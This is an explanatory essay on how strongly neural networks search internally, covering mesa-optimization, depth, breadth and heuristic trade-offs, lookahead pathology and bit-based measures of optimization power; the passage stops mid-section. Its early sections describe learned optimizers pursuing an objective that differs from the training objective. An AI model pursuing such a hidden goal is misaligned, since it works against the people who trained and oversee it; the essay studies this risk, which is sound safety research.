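# Search strength inside AI systems: depth, breadth, heuristic quality and the question of a danger threshold

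## What internal search is and what makes it weak or strong

Internal search is one way a trained neural network can reach its output. The network generates options, evaluates them and chooses based on the results. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights little by little until the outputs score well on some measure. The network's method for getting from input to output comes from training rather than from a programmer, and the people who ran the training usually do not know what it is. If the method involves search, that search may be weak or strong. Search strength combines how far ahead the search looks, how many options it covers and how well it judges them.

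A network that receives a chess position and outputs a move might work by stored response, meaning that training has tied certain patterns on the board to certain moves. The network then outputs the move tied to the pattern, without computing what would happen next. Or it might compare options by their predicted results, working out where each of several moves would lead and outputting one that leads to a good position. The two kinds of network can be indistinguishable by their moves for thousands of games.

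Both methods are older than neural networks. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, imagined a "dictionary" listing the right move for every possible position, but he estimated that there are roughly 10^43 positions, too many for the design to be feasible. Pure search is also infeasible, because following every line of play to the end of the game means checking about 10^120 variations. At one variation per microsecond, a machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Any practical chess player, human or machine, must therefore rely on partial memory, partial search, or both.

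In AI safety, the usual definition of a network that searches comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, not its behavior. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm; its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches over weights, and they call it the base optimizer. If the trained network also searches, they call it a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below"), and the objective it searches with is its mesa-objective.

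The new word is needed because the two objectives can differ. If training rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red, the agent may learn to pursue red things instead. If it does, then in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it will navigate competently to a red object rather than a door.

This definition is binary. A network that compares two options one step ahead with a nearly useless evaluator is a mesa-optimizer, and so is a network that compares thousands of plans twenty steps ahead with an excellent one. Elsewhere in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues treat optimization power as a quantity, measured in bits, but the definition doesn't use it. They also concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to push consistently toward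 some unsafe goal, which is what worries them.

### Depth, breadth and heuristic quality

Depth is how many steps ahead a search follows the consequences of an option. Breadth is how many alternatives it considers at each step. Most searches have to stop before they reach a final outcome, so they need an evaluation heuristic, a quick estimate of how good the situation is at the point where they stop. Heuristic quality is how closely that estimate tracks the true value.

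A driver choosing a route illustrates all of them. The driver is at a junction with three roads. Each road leads to a different second junction, where three more roads run to the destination, so there are nine routes. The driver wants the fastest trip and can estimate the time remaining from a second junction crudely, using straight-line distance, or more accurately, using last month's traffic.

| First road | Minutes to second junction | Minutes on each onward road | Crude estimate of the rest | Better estimate of the rest |
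|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 50, 45, 40 | 25 | 42 |
| Middle | 15 | 30, 35, 40 | 25 | 32 |
| South | 20 | 10, 30, 45 | 30 | 14 |

A search of depth one that covers all three roads and uses the crude estimate gives totals of 35 minutes for North, 40 for Middle and 50 for South. The driver takes North, where the best available trip lasts 50 minutes. If only the depth changes, to two, the driver follows all nine routes to the end and finds a 30-minute trip by South. With the depth still at two but the breadth cut to the first two roads listed at each junction, four routes remain. None of them goes by South, so the driver takes Middle, at 45 minutes. With depth one and all three roads again, but traffic figures in place of the crude estimate, the totals are 52, 47 and 34 minutes, and the driver takes South without having looked past the second junction.

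At depth two the example no longer needed a heuristic, because every route had reached the destination. Chess programs need one because they can rarely search to the end of the game. Shannon's heuristic added up the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. He pointed out that it fails if the search stops halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side briefly appears to be a queen ahead. So the same formula can be a good heuristic or a terrible one depending on where the search stops.

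Breadth made the search slow. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side takes around a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond. Shannon therefore proposed a second function to decide which moves were worth exploring. Human experts are far more selective than his exhaustive program. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, examined 16 variations and 44 positions in total. Shannon also saw that one could make the program weaker or stronger by changing the depth of calculation or by adding and removing terms in the evaluation.

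Psychologists who model human planning use the same quantities. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* mentions that people who cannot search everything may sample only a few promising routes or sample many routes to a limited depth. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model of a novice with a model of an expert that differs in search depth and in the sophistication of its value function.

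### Inside the network or around it

A search can also run outside the network. In Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, a conventional program built around a neural network does the searching. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out lines of play, gives more attention to those that look promising, and plays the move it has visited most often. The network only suggests moves to try and estimates who is winning. This is external search, and anyone can measure its depth and breadth by logging the positions the program visits.

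In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without the surrounding program. The network got a single forward pass for each position, meaning one trip of the input through its layers, and still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. A big enough collection of pattern-matching rules might do as well. For instance, a network could learn to recognize the shape of a knight fork on the board and play it. The rating alone therefore does not show internal search, but Jenner and colleagues also found that in some difficult positions the network represents its own later moves and depends on those representations when it picks the current one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead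 and more than one line of play.

Language models add a case in between. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model to write out a whole search tree as text, including positions and evaluations, before naming its move. They call this internal search, and it does run without a controlling program, but the search is readable in the model's output. The prompt also sets its size, with depths of 1 to 3 and breadths of 2 to 5 in the training data. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes similar training on written-out searches through mazes. In small mazes, models that wrote only the solution did about as well as models that wrote out the search, but they fell further behind as the mazes grew.

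Hidden search, which never appears as text, is much harder to assess. It need not visit options one at a time. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares a model's internal states with the set of all points exactly *d* steps from the start of a network of paths, a set that follows every branch at once. Search can also run over constraints instead of moves or plans. *Searching for Search*, an essay on detecting such processes, points out that people often search this way. A chess player looks for threats that any acceptable plan must deal with, and so discards most plans without considering them individually. Counting candidate moves would miss this kind of search. The same essay gives reasons to expect limits on hidden search in transformers, the standard architecture of language models. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits the number of consecutive steps. The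 layers also do not share weights, so a network that needs its evaluator at several stages has to learn it several times.

### Stored results of earlier optimization

The distinction between storing responses and searching for them is fairly clear when comparing a dictionary with a tree-search program. It is less clear in trained networks, because the responses they store are often the results of earlier searches.

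After comparing all nine routes every morning for a year, the driver might simply take South on rainy Mondays. The driver no longer compares routes, but the choice still reflects the earlier comparisons. Computer scientists call this amortization, after the accounting term for spreading out a cost. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes a family of problems, each of which asks for the answer *y* (such as a route) that minimizes a function *f*(*y*; *x*) in a situation *x* (such as this morning's traffic). Instead of solving each problem from scratch, one trains a model to predict the answer directly from *x*. In one image-modeling task, a trained model cut the time for a batch of 1,024 problems from 8 seconds to 0.4 milliseconds at the same quality.

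Beren, a researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, brought the distinction into discussions of AI risk with the essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each situation as it arises, while an amortized optimizer applies a mapping it learned from past solutions. Beren argues that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior, but an amortized one can go only as far as its learned mapping generalizes. In these terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that has formed inside an amortized one.

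Why would training ever produce one, if stored answers are so cheap? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Training has a total optimization power *P* to spend, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own response. Building a network that can apply *x* units of search to whatever situation it meets costs *f*(*x*), this *f* being a cost of construction and unrelated to Amos's. Whatever is left over goes into tuning stored responses, and has to be shared among all *N* situations. The power available in each situation is then

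(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and building a searcher with *x* = 5 uses 600 units. With 10 kinds of situation, storing everything gives 100 units per situation, while building the searcher gives only 45. With 1,000 kinds, storing everything gives 1 unit and the searcher gives 5.4, so variety favors search. The model is admittedly crude, and it assumes that no two situations can share a response, though neural networks are good at making situations share responses.

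In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network able to play chess well by itself would have to learn something like tree search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) in effect tested amortization on a large scale in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish 16, a powerful search-based engine, evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing, and trained networks to predict its evaluations. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and the paper describes it as using no explicit search. It was still much weaker than Stockfish, rating 2299 to the engine's 2711 in a tournament among the programs.

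To choose a move, a small program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. This is external search, because the program generates options, evaluates them with the network and chooses by the result. The search is as broad as the rules allow and has almost no depth, but its heuristic is superb. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that names a move directly, which looks like a pure stored response. Either version may still look ahead within the forward pass, and the training method does not settle whether it does.

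Other systems mix the two by design. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) presents expert iteration, in which a slow tree search (the expert) finds good moves, a fast network (the apprentice) learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next round of search. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds on the same loop for language models. Leela's makers also train its network this way, to reproduce how often the tree search visited each move. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in this same network, so it seems to do more than store search results. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then found thousands of chess puzzles in which its middle layers look ahead and arrive at the winning move, but its last layers replace that move with a safer-looking one. When they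 pushed the network's internal states away from its learned preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of those puzzles. Search and habit evidently coexist in one forward pass, and habit sometimes overrides the move that search found.

Amos's tutorial includes a parameter, *K*, that moves a model from one to the other. A fully amortized model never uses the cost *f* after training, while a semi-amortized model does, typically to improve a learned guess in *K* small steps. At *K* = 0 the output comes entirely from what the model learned in training, and at a large *K* the process is ordinary optimization from a good starting point. There is no sharp change at any value in between. DragonGod, a forum writer who summarized Beren's essay in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, accordingly prefers to describe the two as ends of a spectrum.

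If search comes in degrees, a yes-or-no definition leaves out how strongly a given network searches, which is what we would most like to know. It is unclear whether depth, breadth and heuristic quality reduce to a single scale on which any two networks could be compared. The driver reached South either by looking further or by estimating better, which suggests that they can at least substitute for one another. If there is such a scale, it may be hard to tell where a network falls on it, because the search may be hidden in the weights and mixed with stored answers. Another open question is whether there is a point on the scale at which a search with the wrong objective becomes dangerous.

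## How depth, breadth and heuristic quality trade off in theory

The number of positions a search must cover grows exponentially with depth. If a player has *b* options at every step and a search follows all of them for *d* steps, it reaches *b*^*d* final positions, because each step multiplies the count by *b*. With 35 legal moves in a typical chess position, a later estimate than Shannon's 30, looking two moves ahead for each side (*d* = 4) means 35^4 = 1,500,625 final positions. A fifth step raises the count to 52.5 million, so a computer 35 times as fast can search only one step deeper in the same time.

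Considering fewer moves at each step lets a search look further ahead with the same computation. A search that considers only six moves at each step can look eight steps ahead with about the same computation, reaching 1,679,616 final positions, but the best move may not be among the six.

### Pruning

Alpha-beta pruning can save about as much without that risk. It speeds up minimax, the standard way of searching a two-player game, which works backward from the final positions and takes the highest value at the player's own turns and the lowest at the opponent's. Suppose a program has found that one move is worth 3, and the first reply it examines to another move brings that move's value down to 1. The opponent can hold the second move to 1 or less, so the program drops it without examining the other 34 replies. Its final choice is as good as a full search would give.

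How much this saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. It saves the most when the program always examines the strongest move first. The program then only has to prove that the player can get at least some value *v* and that the opponent can keep the player from getting more than *v*. With two turns each, the first proof needs one good move at each of the player's turns and all of the opponent's replies, which takes 35^2 = 1,225 final positions. The second needs all of the player's moves and one good reply to each, which takes another 1,225. Both counts include the final position reached when both sides play their best, so the total is 2,449 instead of 1,500,625.

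For any *b* and *d*, the best case is *b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1 leaf positions, where the brackets mean rounding up and down. The Chessprogramming wiki traces this formula to Michael Levin in 1961, and the classic analysis is Knuth and Moore's *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning* (1975). Since the exponent is halved, a program with perfect ordering can search eight steps deep by evaluating about twice as many leaf positions as a full search to four. With the worst ordering, it prunes nothing.

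Griffith, an early researcher on game-playing programs, pointed out, however, that a program able to order moves perfectly would already know the best move in every position and would not need to search. In practice, the program guesses the order. *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, a short teaching text, recommends sorting moves by the evaluation function and describes the best case as reasonably close to usual behavior. A heuristic too crude to choose the move by itself may therefore still order moves well enough to nearly double the search depth.

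### What a better heuristic saves

A* search is the standard method for problems without an opponent, such as puzzles and route-finding. For each position it has reached, A* adds the steps taken so far to the heuristic's estimate of the steps remaining, then continues from the position with the lowest total. If the heuristic never overestimates, A* returns the shortest solution. With a perfect heuristic, it goes almost directly to that solution.

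An imperfect heuristic makes A* explore wrong branches, and we can calculate how far it follows them. Suppose the solution is *d* steps away, moves can be undone, and the heuristic underestimates every distance by a fraction δ. After *j* steps in the wrong direction, the true remaining distance is *d* + *j*, because the way to the solution leads back through the start. The estimated length of a solution through that position is *j* + (1 − δ)(*d* + *j*). A* keeps going while this is below *d*, which is true when *j* is below δ*d*/(2 − δ). The number of positions it examines therefore grows roughly as *b*^(δ*d*/(2 − δ)). With a branching factor *b* = 10 and *d* = 18, an error of 20% lets wrong branches run for 2 steps, or about 100 positions. An error of 50% lets them run for 6 steps, or about a million positions. With no heuristic, the figure is 10^18.

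John Gaschnig established this bound in 1979, and Judea Pearl's 1984 textbook on heuristics also covers it, according to *The Time Complexity of A∗ with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces* (Dinh, Dinh and colleagues, 2012). A* does much less work when the heuristic's error stays within a fixed number of steps than when the error grows with distance. If the heuristic is never more than 4 steps too low, A* abandons a wrong branch within about 2 steps however far away the solution is, so the total work grows only in proportion to *d*.

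These formulas are hard to apply, because to measure a heuristic's error one needs the optimal solutions it was supposed to help find. Richard Korf, Michael Reid and Stefan Edelkamp (2001) found a way around this in a paper that also appears in Edelkamp's *Heuristic Search* (2002). They described a heuristic by how often it gives each value, which anyone can estimate by sampling positions. They studied a memory-saving version of A* that searches repeatedly with a rising limit *c* on the total. A position *i* steps from the start stays within the limit if its heuristic value is at most *c* − *i*. If there are *N*ᵢ positions at that distance, and *P*(*x*) is the share of positions with a heuristic value of *x* or less, the search examines

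*N*₀*P*(*c*) + *N*₁*P*(*c* − 1) + … + *N*_c*P*(0)

positions. This predicted the work on Rubik's Cube and on sliding-tile puzzles to within 1%. It also has a surprising consequence. If *N*ᵢ grows by a factor of *b* with each step, so does the whole sum. On Rubik's Cube each additional step multiplies the work by about 13.35, with or without a heuristic. The heuristic acts like a fixed cut in depth.

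The Five Puzzle, which has five sliding tiles on a two-by-three board, shows the size of such a cut. A common heuristic for it adds up how far each tile is from its proper place. Using the published frequencies of the heuristic's values, the formula gives a search that does about 15% of the work of one without a heuristic. Each extra step of depth on this small board multiplies the work by only 1.353, so the heuristic lets a search go about six steps deeper with the same work.

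Dinh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for accurate heuristics. They proved that if the error is at most a fraction δ of the true distance, and there are few nearly optimal solutions, the branching factor falls from *b* to about *b*^δ. The 2001 analysis rests on a different assumption, that heuristic values have the same distribution at every depth. A heuristic that always returns at least half the true distance can't satisfy this, because its values have to rise with distance. Such a heuristic removes a share of the depth instead of a fixed number of steps, and halving the depth has the same effect on *b*^*d* as replacing *b* with its square root.

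Dinh and colleagues tested how heuristic error affects A* search on a puzzle resembling sudoku, with 44 empty cells and 20 possible actions at each step. They gave A* the true remaining distance, reduced by a chosen percentage. It examined 87 positions with a 2% error, 2,530 with a 5% error and 475,269 with a 9.75% error. They also proved that in the worst case, where nearly optimal solutions are overwhelmingly common, A* with an accurate heuristic does almost as much work as a search with no heuristic.

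### An exchange rate between breadth and evaluation

A simpler kind of search, called best-of-*n*, has no depth. It draws *n* candidates at random and keeps the one that an evaluator scores highest. For this method, we can calculate exactly how many extra candidates make up for a poor evaluator.

Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and so do the evaluator's scores. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

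true value = ρ × score + an error unrelated to the score.

The average error in predicting true value from the score stays zero when the highest-scoring candidate is picked. If *m*(*n*) is the average of the highest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between score and true value, the chosen candidate's true value is on average ρ × *m*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean. For 1,000 draws, *m* is about 3.24, so an evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 gains about 1.62 standard deviations from 1,000 candidates, roughly what a perfect evaluator gains from 12 (1.63).

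| Candidates | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 | Perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 4.86 |

Adding breadth soon brings little improvement, because *m*(*n*) rises so slowly. With 1,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as increasing the number of candidates to nearly 12,000. At a correlation of 0.1, choosing from a million candidates yields a smaller gain than choosing perfectly between two.

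These results depend on the bell-curve assumption and on the correlation between the evaluator's scores and true value holding among the very highest scores, because a wide search picks from those. If the evaluator's worst mistakes are concentrated there, widening the search can lower the true value of what it picks.

### When looking further ahead makes things worse

In the bell-curve model, more search never hurts. Most researchers assumed the same about depth until 1979, when Dana Nau found games in which deeper minimax search leads to worse moves, an effect now known as lookahead pathology. Beal found the same effect in 1980. According to Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, he had hoped to prove that minimax reduces errors and called his contrary result "disappointing".

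Searching deeper can make minimax less accurate because of the way it combines errors. Suppose every position is either won or lost, and the evaluator has a 10% chance of misjudging each one, independently of the rest. In a lost position with two moves, both lead to positions that the opponent wins, and minimax wrongly scores the original position as a win if the evaluator misjudges either of them. This happens 19% of the time. With 35 moves, it happens more than 97% of the time. Errors can also cancel, since a player with several winning moves needs to recognize only one. In Beal's model, though, errors accumulated faster than they canceled, and each further level of search made the result less reliable.

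Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proved a general version for evaluators that give their top score with some minimum probability in any position, largely regardless of the scores of other positions at the same depth. If there are enough options at each step, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that all moves get the same top score, in which case the program has to choose at random.

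Nau also simulated two games that differ only in how neighboring positions are related. Both use a board whose squares are each marked as a win for one player. The players take turns cutting the board into equal strips and keeping one, and the last square decides the winner. In one game the marks are random. In the other, each possible cut adds or subtracts a point, and a square's mark depends on the total of the cuts leading to it, so squares that share most of their cuts tend to have the same winner. The evaluator counts favorable squares. The table gives the share of correct choices between a winning and a losing move, with five strips per cut and seven moves left. Guessing would score 50%.

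| Search depth | Random marks | Related marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |

Accuracy reaches 100% in both games at depth six, because the search then evaluates positions one move from the end, where the evaluator correctly separates wins from losses. Breadth also matters, since accuracy in the random game rises with depth, from 76.2% to 81.1%, when each cut makes two strips instead of five.

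Chess programs play better when they search deeper, so some feature of chess must prevent the pathology. In 1982, Beal, and separately Bratko and Gams, argued that this feature is the similarity between neighboring positions. A single move usually changes a chess position only a little, as in the game with related marks. Pearl suggested that early endings help. He showed that, for one class of games, the evaluator's error would have to fall by more than half with each further step to prevent pathology, but that the pathology disappears if some lines of play end early, as they do in chess when someone blunders into checkmate.

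Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, gives an explanation that requires neither. Real evaluators return a number rather than a verdict of won or lost. *Why Minimax Works*, an earlier paper by Luštrek, Bratko and Gams, shows that deeper positions tend to be further from even, so an evaluator whose numerical errors stay the same size is less likely to get the winner wrong there. If the evaluator can return only a few different values, the pathology returns.

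The protection isn't complete. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations where deeper search hurts in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the single-player 8-puzzle. Luštrek also found the same effect in route-finding on maps from commercial computer games, where it was common but mild.

Monte Carlo tree search, which Leela uses with its network, has a different weakness because it averages the values it finds. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) invented games in which every winning position has one guaranteed winning move, and any other move turns the win into a loss with a probability they call the critical rate. They proved that at a critical rate of 1, more search can make the choice worse even with a perfect evaluator, provided the settings force the search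 to spread its visits evenly. Many steps down, the share of won positions is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one, so the averages no longer distinguish the two. Looking one step ahead with the same evaluator would give the right move every time.

They then ran simulations with imperfect evaluators modeled on Stockfish's, raising the search budget from 10 positions to 100,000. At a critical rate of 1, accuracy fell as the budget grew under every setting they tried. At 0.9, the drop occurred mainly with many options and wide exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. In real chess, 40–50% of the positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, which seems to undercut the idea that neighboring chess positions are alike. However, they counted any advantage in a deep Stockfish search as a win, so a tiny slip in a nearly even position would count as turning a win into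 a loss. Whether Monte Carlo tree search suffers from pathology in real games is still open.

Changing how the search combines its estimates can remove the problem. Nau treated the evaluator's scores as independent probabilities of winning and multiplied them instead of taking the highest or lowest. In the two-strip random game, accuracy then rose with depth. Ten moves from the end, at depth six, this method chose correctly 68.4% of the time, compared with 65.0% for minimax. Against a minimax player with the same depth, breadth and heuristic, it was only slightly stronger, winning 54% of its games.

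### A game with no apparent heuristic

In all these trade-offs, the heuristic gives some information about the outcome. In a 2019 online discussion of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, one participant proposed a game in which no such information seems to be available. Two players start with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds "A" or "B" to the end and replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits, and changing one letter of the text scrambles all of them. The first player wins if the first bit of the hash is 1 after ten turns.

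The game can be played in only 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so a full search is trivial. A search that stops after nine turns is useless because nobody knows how to tell a promising hash from an unpromising one. Extra breadth can't make up for the missing turn, and neither can a better evaluator unless it computes the remaining hashes. Alpha-beta pruning could settle the game by checking only 63 final strings in the best case, but the program has no basis for choosing which letter to try first.

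A stored table could still be enough to win, since a game that always starts from the same string has only 1,023 positions that require a move. The participant therefore added a one-player version that starts from a random string. In this version, a single guess succeeds half the time, and following just two sequences of letters to the end raises that to about 75%, which is better than following any number of sequences only to depth nine.

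The game was a reply to someone who had claimed that heuristics alone can achieve any level of performance. That person granted the example but limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, and admitted having no definition of them. The restriction is partly reasonable. Chess is full of regularities that heuristics can exploit, which is why the networks of Ruoss and colleagues play so well with almost no depth. But some practical tasks resemble the game, such as finding a password from its hash, because cryptographers design hash functions to destroy those regularities. Others fall in between. Another participant described a child who solved logic puzzles by trial and error, learned to recognize solutions at a glance, and had to return to trial and error whenever the puzzles changed.

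### One ranking or many

Ranking searchers on a single task is simple in principle. Each searcher attempts the task many times, and we compare the average results. In the bell-curve model, the formula ρ × *m*(*n*) puts every combination of breadth and evaluator on one scale.

Which of two search programs is stronger can depend on the task. One program might follow every line for ten steps with a worthless evaluator, while another looks one step ahead with the evaluator trained by Ruoss and colleagues. The deep searcher plays the hashing game perfectly, while the shallow one has to guess. At chess, the shallow searcher plays at grandmaster level, and the deep one moves at random until a forced checkmate comes within ten steps.

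Theory does allow a partial order, in which one searcher ranks above another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. For example, if one A* heuristic gives higher estimates than another everywhere, and neither ever overestimates, then the higher one never makes A* examine more positions. Dinh and colleagues call this property dominance. When each heuristic is higher in some positions, there is no such guarantee either way.

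Even a searcher with more depth, more breadth and an equally good heuristic can do worse than another on tasks where lookahead pathology occurs. Any single number for search strength therefore has to refer to a particular task, or to a mix of tasks whose weights somebody has chosen.

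## Measuring search power in bits

One way to score a searcher on a single task is to ask how often chance would do as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned the answer into a number. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best, finds the share that rank at least as high as the outcome achieved, and converts that share to bits:

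bits of optimization = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

If a searcher achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good as the one achieved. That share is 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so the best outcome, with a share of 1/8, scores 3 bits. The worst scores 0 because all eight outcomes are at least as good.

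The driver's nine routes take 30, 45, 50, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60 and 65 minutes. Looking one step ahead with the crude estimate led to a 50-minute trip at best, which scores 0.85 bits because five of the nine routes are at least that fast. The narrow two-step search found the 45-minute trip, which scores 2.17 bits. The 30-minute trip scores 3.17 bits, whether the driver finds it by following all nine routes to the end or by looking one step ahead with good traffic figures. The measure compares different mixes of depth, breadth and heuristic quality, but only by ignoring how the searcher reached its result.

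Bits from independent tasks add up. If random play would match a player's result one time in eight in each of two unrelated games, it would match both results one time in 64, so 3 bits plus 3 bits make 6. The total therefore depends on what counts as the task. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers did their work once, while the machine had to find good moves again in every game.

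### The default distribution

Counting outcomes works only if they are equally likely, and in most real tasks they are not. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) therefore replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the searcher does nothing or takes some default action. The score becomes minus the base-2 logarithm of the default probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, so a score of two bits means that this probability was 1/4. If an action has uncertain results, its score is the average over those results. The score still depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so the second-best outcome scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or much worse. Some researchers prefer measures based on utility for this reason.

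A commenter on their essay illustrated the need for a default with an absurd case. If the list of outcomes includes a vast number of ways the laws of physics might break, all ranked at the bottom, then anyone rates as a superb optimizer under simple counting just because the laws hold. A sensible default avoids this by giving the broken worlds almost no probability.

However, the default can change a score a great deal. If an inattentive driver would follow the road signs, and the signs lead to the 30-minute route nine times out of ten, the same trip scores 0.15 bits instead of 3.17.

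Yudkowsky noticed that people shift the default without realizing it. A solution that is obvious to humans seems likely to turn up anyway, so people give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He thought people kept insisting that AI had made no progress partly because they were measuring machines against a default that already included human intelligence.

### KL divergence and best-of-*n*

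Researchers who train language models usually count bits in another way. They compare the probabilities that a model gave to its possible outputs before some optimization, *p*, with the probabilities afterward, *q*. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is

*D*(*q*‖*p*) = the average of log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) over outputs *y* drawn from *q*.

The KL divergence of the optimized model's outputs from the original model's is zero if optimization has changed nothing, and it grows as the optimized model favors outputs that used to be rare. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

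OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), an article on the mathematics of optimizing imperfect scores, uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place. One of its cases connects this measure to Yudkowsky's. Suppose someone draws outputs from *p* until one falls in a chosen set, and keeps that one. Every output in the set becomes more likely by the same factor, one divided by the set's original probability, so the divergence is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the set is the best quarter of all outputs, the divergence is 2 bits.

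Best-of-*n* doesn't confine itself to any such set, but we can still calculate its divergence exactly if no two candidates ever tie. Give each candidate a percentile *u* between 0 and 1, so that *u* = 0.9 means a higher score than 90% of outputs. For a single random draw, all percentiles are equally likely, so the density is 1 everywhere. The best of *n* draws lies below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*^*n*. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile, *n* *u*^(*n*−1). The ratio of the two densities is the same expression, and its natural logarithm is

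log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*.

The divergence is the average of this over winners, so we only need the winner's average log *u*. For a single random draw, −log *u* behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that burns out at random after one year on average. The winner has the highest *u*, and so the smallest −log *u*, which makes it the first of *n* bulbs to burn out. With *n* bulbs running, the first failure comes after 1/*n* of a year on average. The average of log *u* is therefore −1/*n*, and

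KL divergence of best-of-*n* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats.

For a single draw this is zero. For large *n* it is almost exactly log *n* − 1.

OpenAI gave the formula for distributions in which no single output has a positive probability. Language models choose among separate strings of text, so they don't meet this condition, but several papers treated the formula as exact for them. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound.

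Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-*n* returns the bad one only if all *n* draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^*n*. If the good output became certain, its probability would only double, so the divergence can't exceed 1 bit. At *n* = 8 the true divergence is 0.96 bits, while the formula gives 1.74. At *n* = 1,000 the true divergence rounds to 1 bit, while the formula gives 8.52. The formula keeps rising with *n*, but further draws don't improve the result once the best possible output is among the candidates.

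The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to come up twice. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ nats. With eight candidates and no response likelier than one in a million, this bound is about 0.0001 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for a modest number of long responses but can be badly wrong for yes-or-no answers. For doubtful cases, they propose an estimator that also uses the probability the model gave to the selected response.

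### Three numbers for eight candidates

Suppose best-of-8 chooses among candidates with continuous scores, and the evaluator ranks them correctly. Three reasonable ways to measure this optimization give 3, 1.74 and 3.92 bits.

The figure of 3 bits is log₂ 8, the logarithm of the number of candidates. It would also be the KL divergence if the method always returned something from the top eighth of outputs. Best-of-8 fails to do this 34% of the time, because all eight candidates miss the top eighth with probability (7/8)^8.

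KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution of outputs has moved from the default, so it accounts for those misses. Here it is log 8 − 7/8 = 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits.

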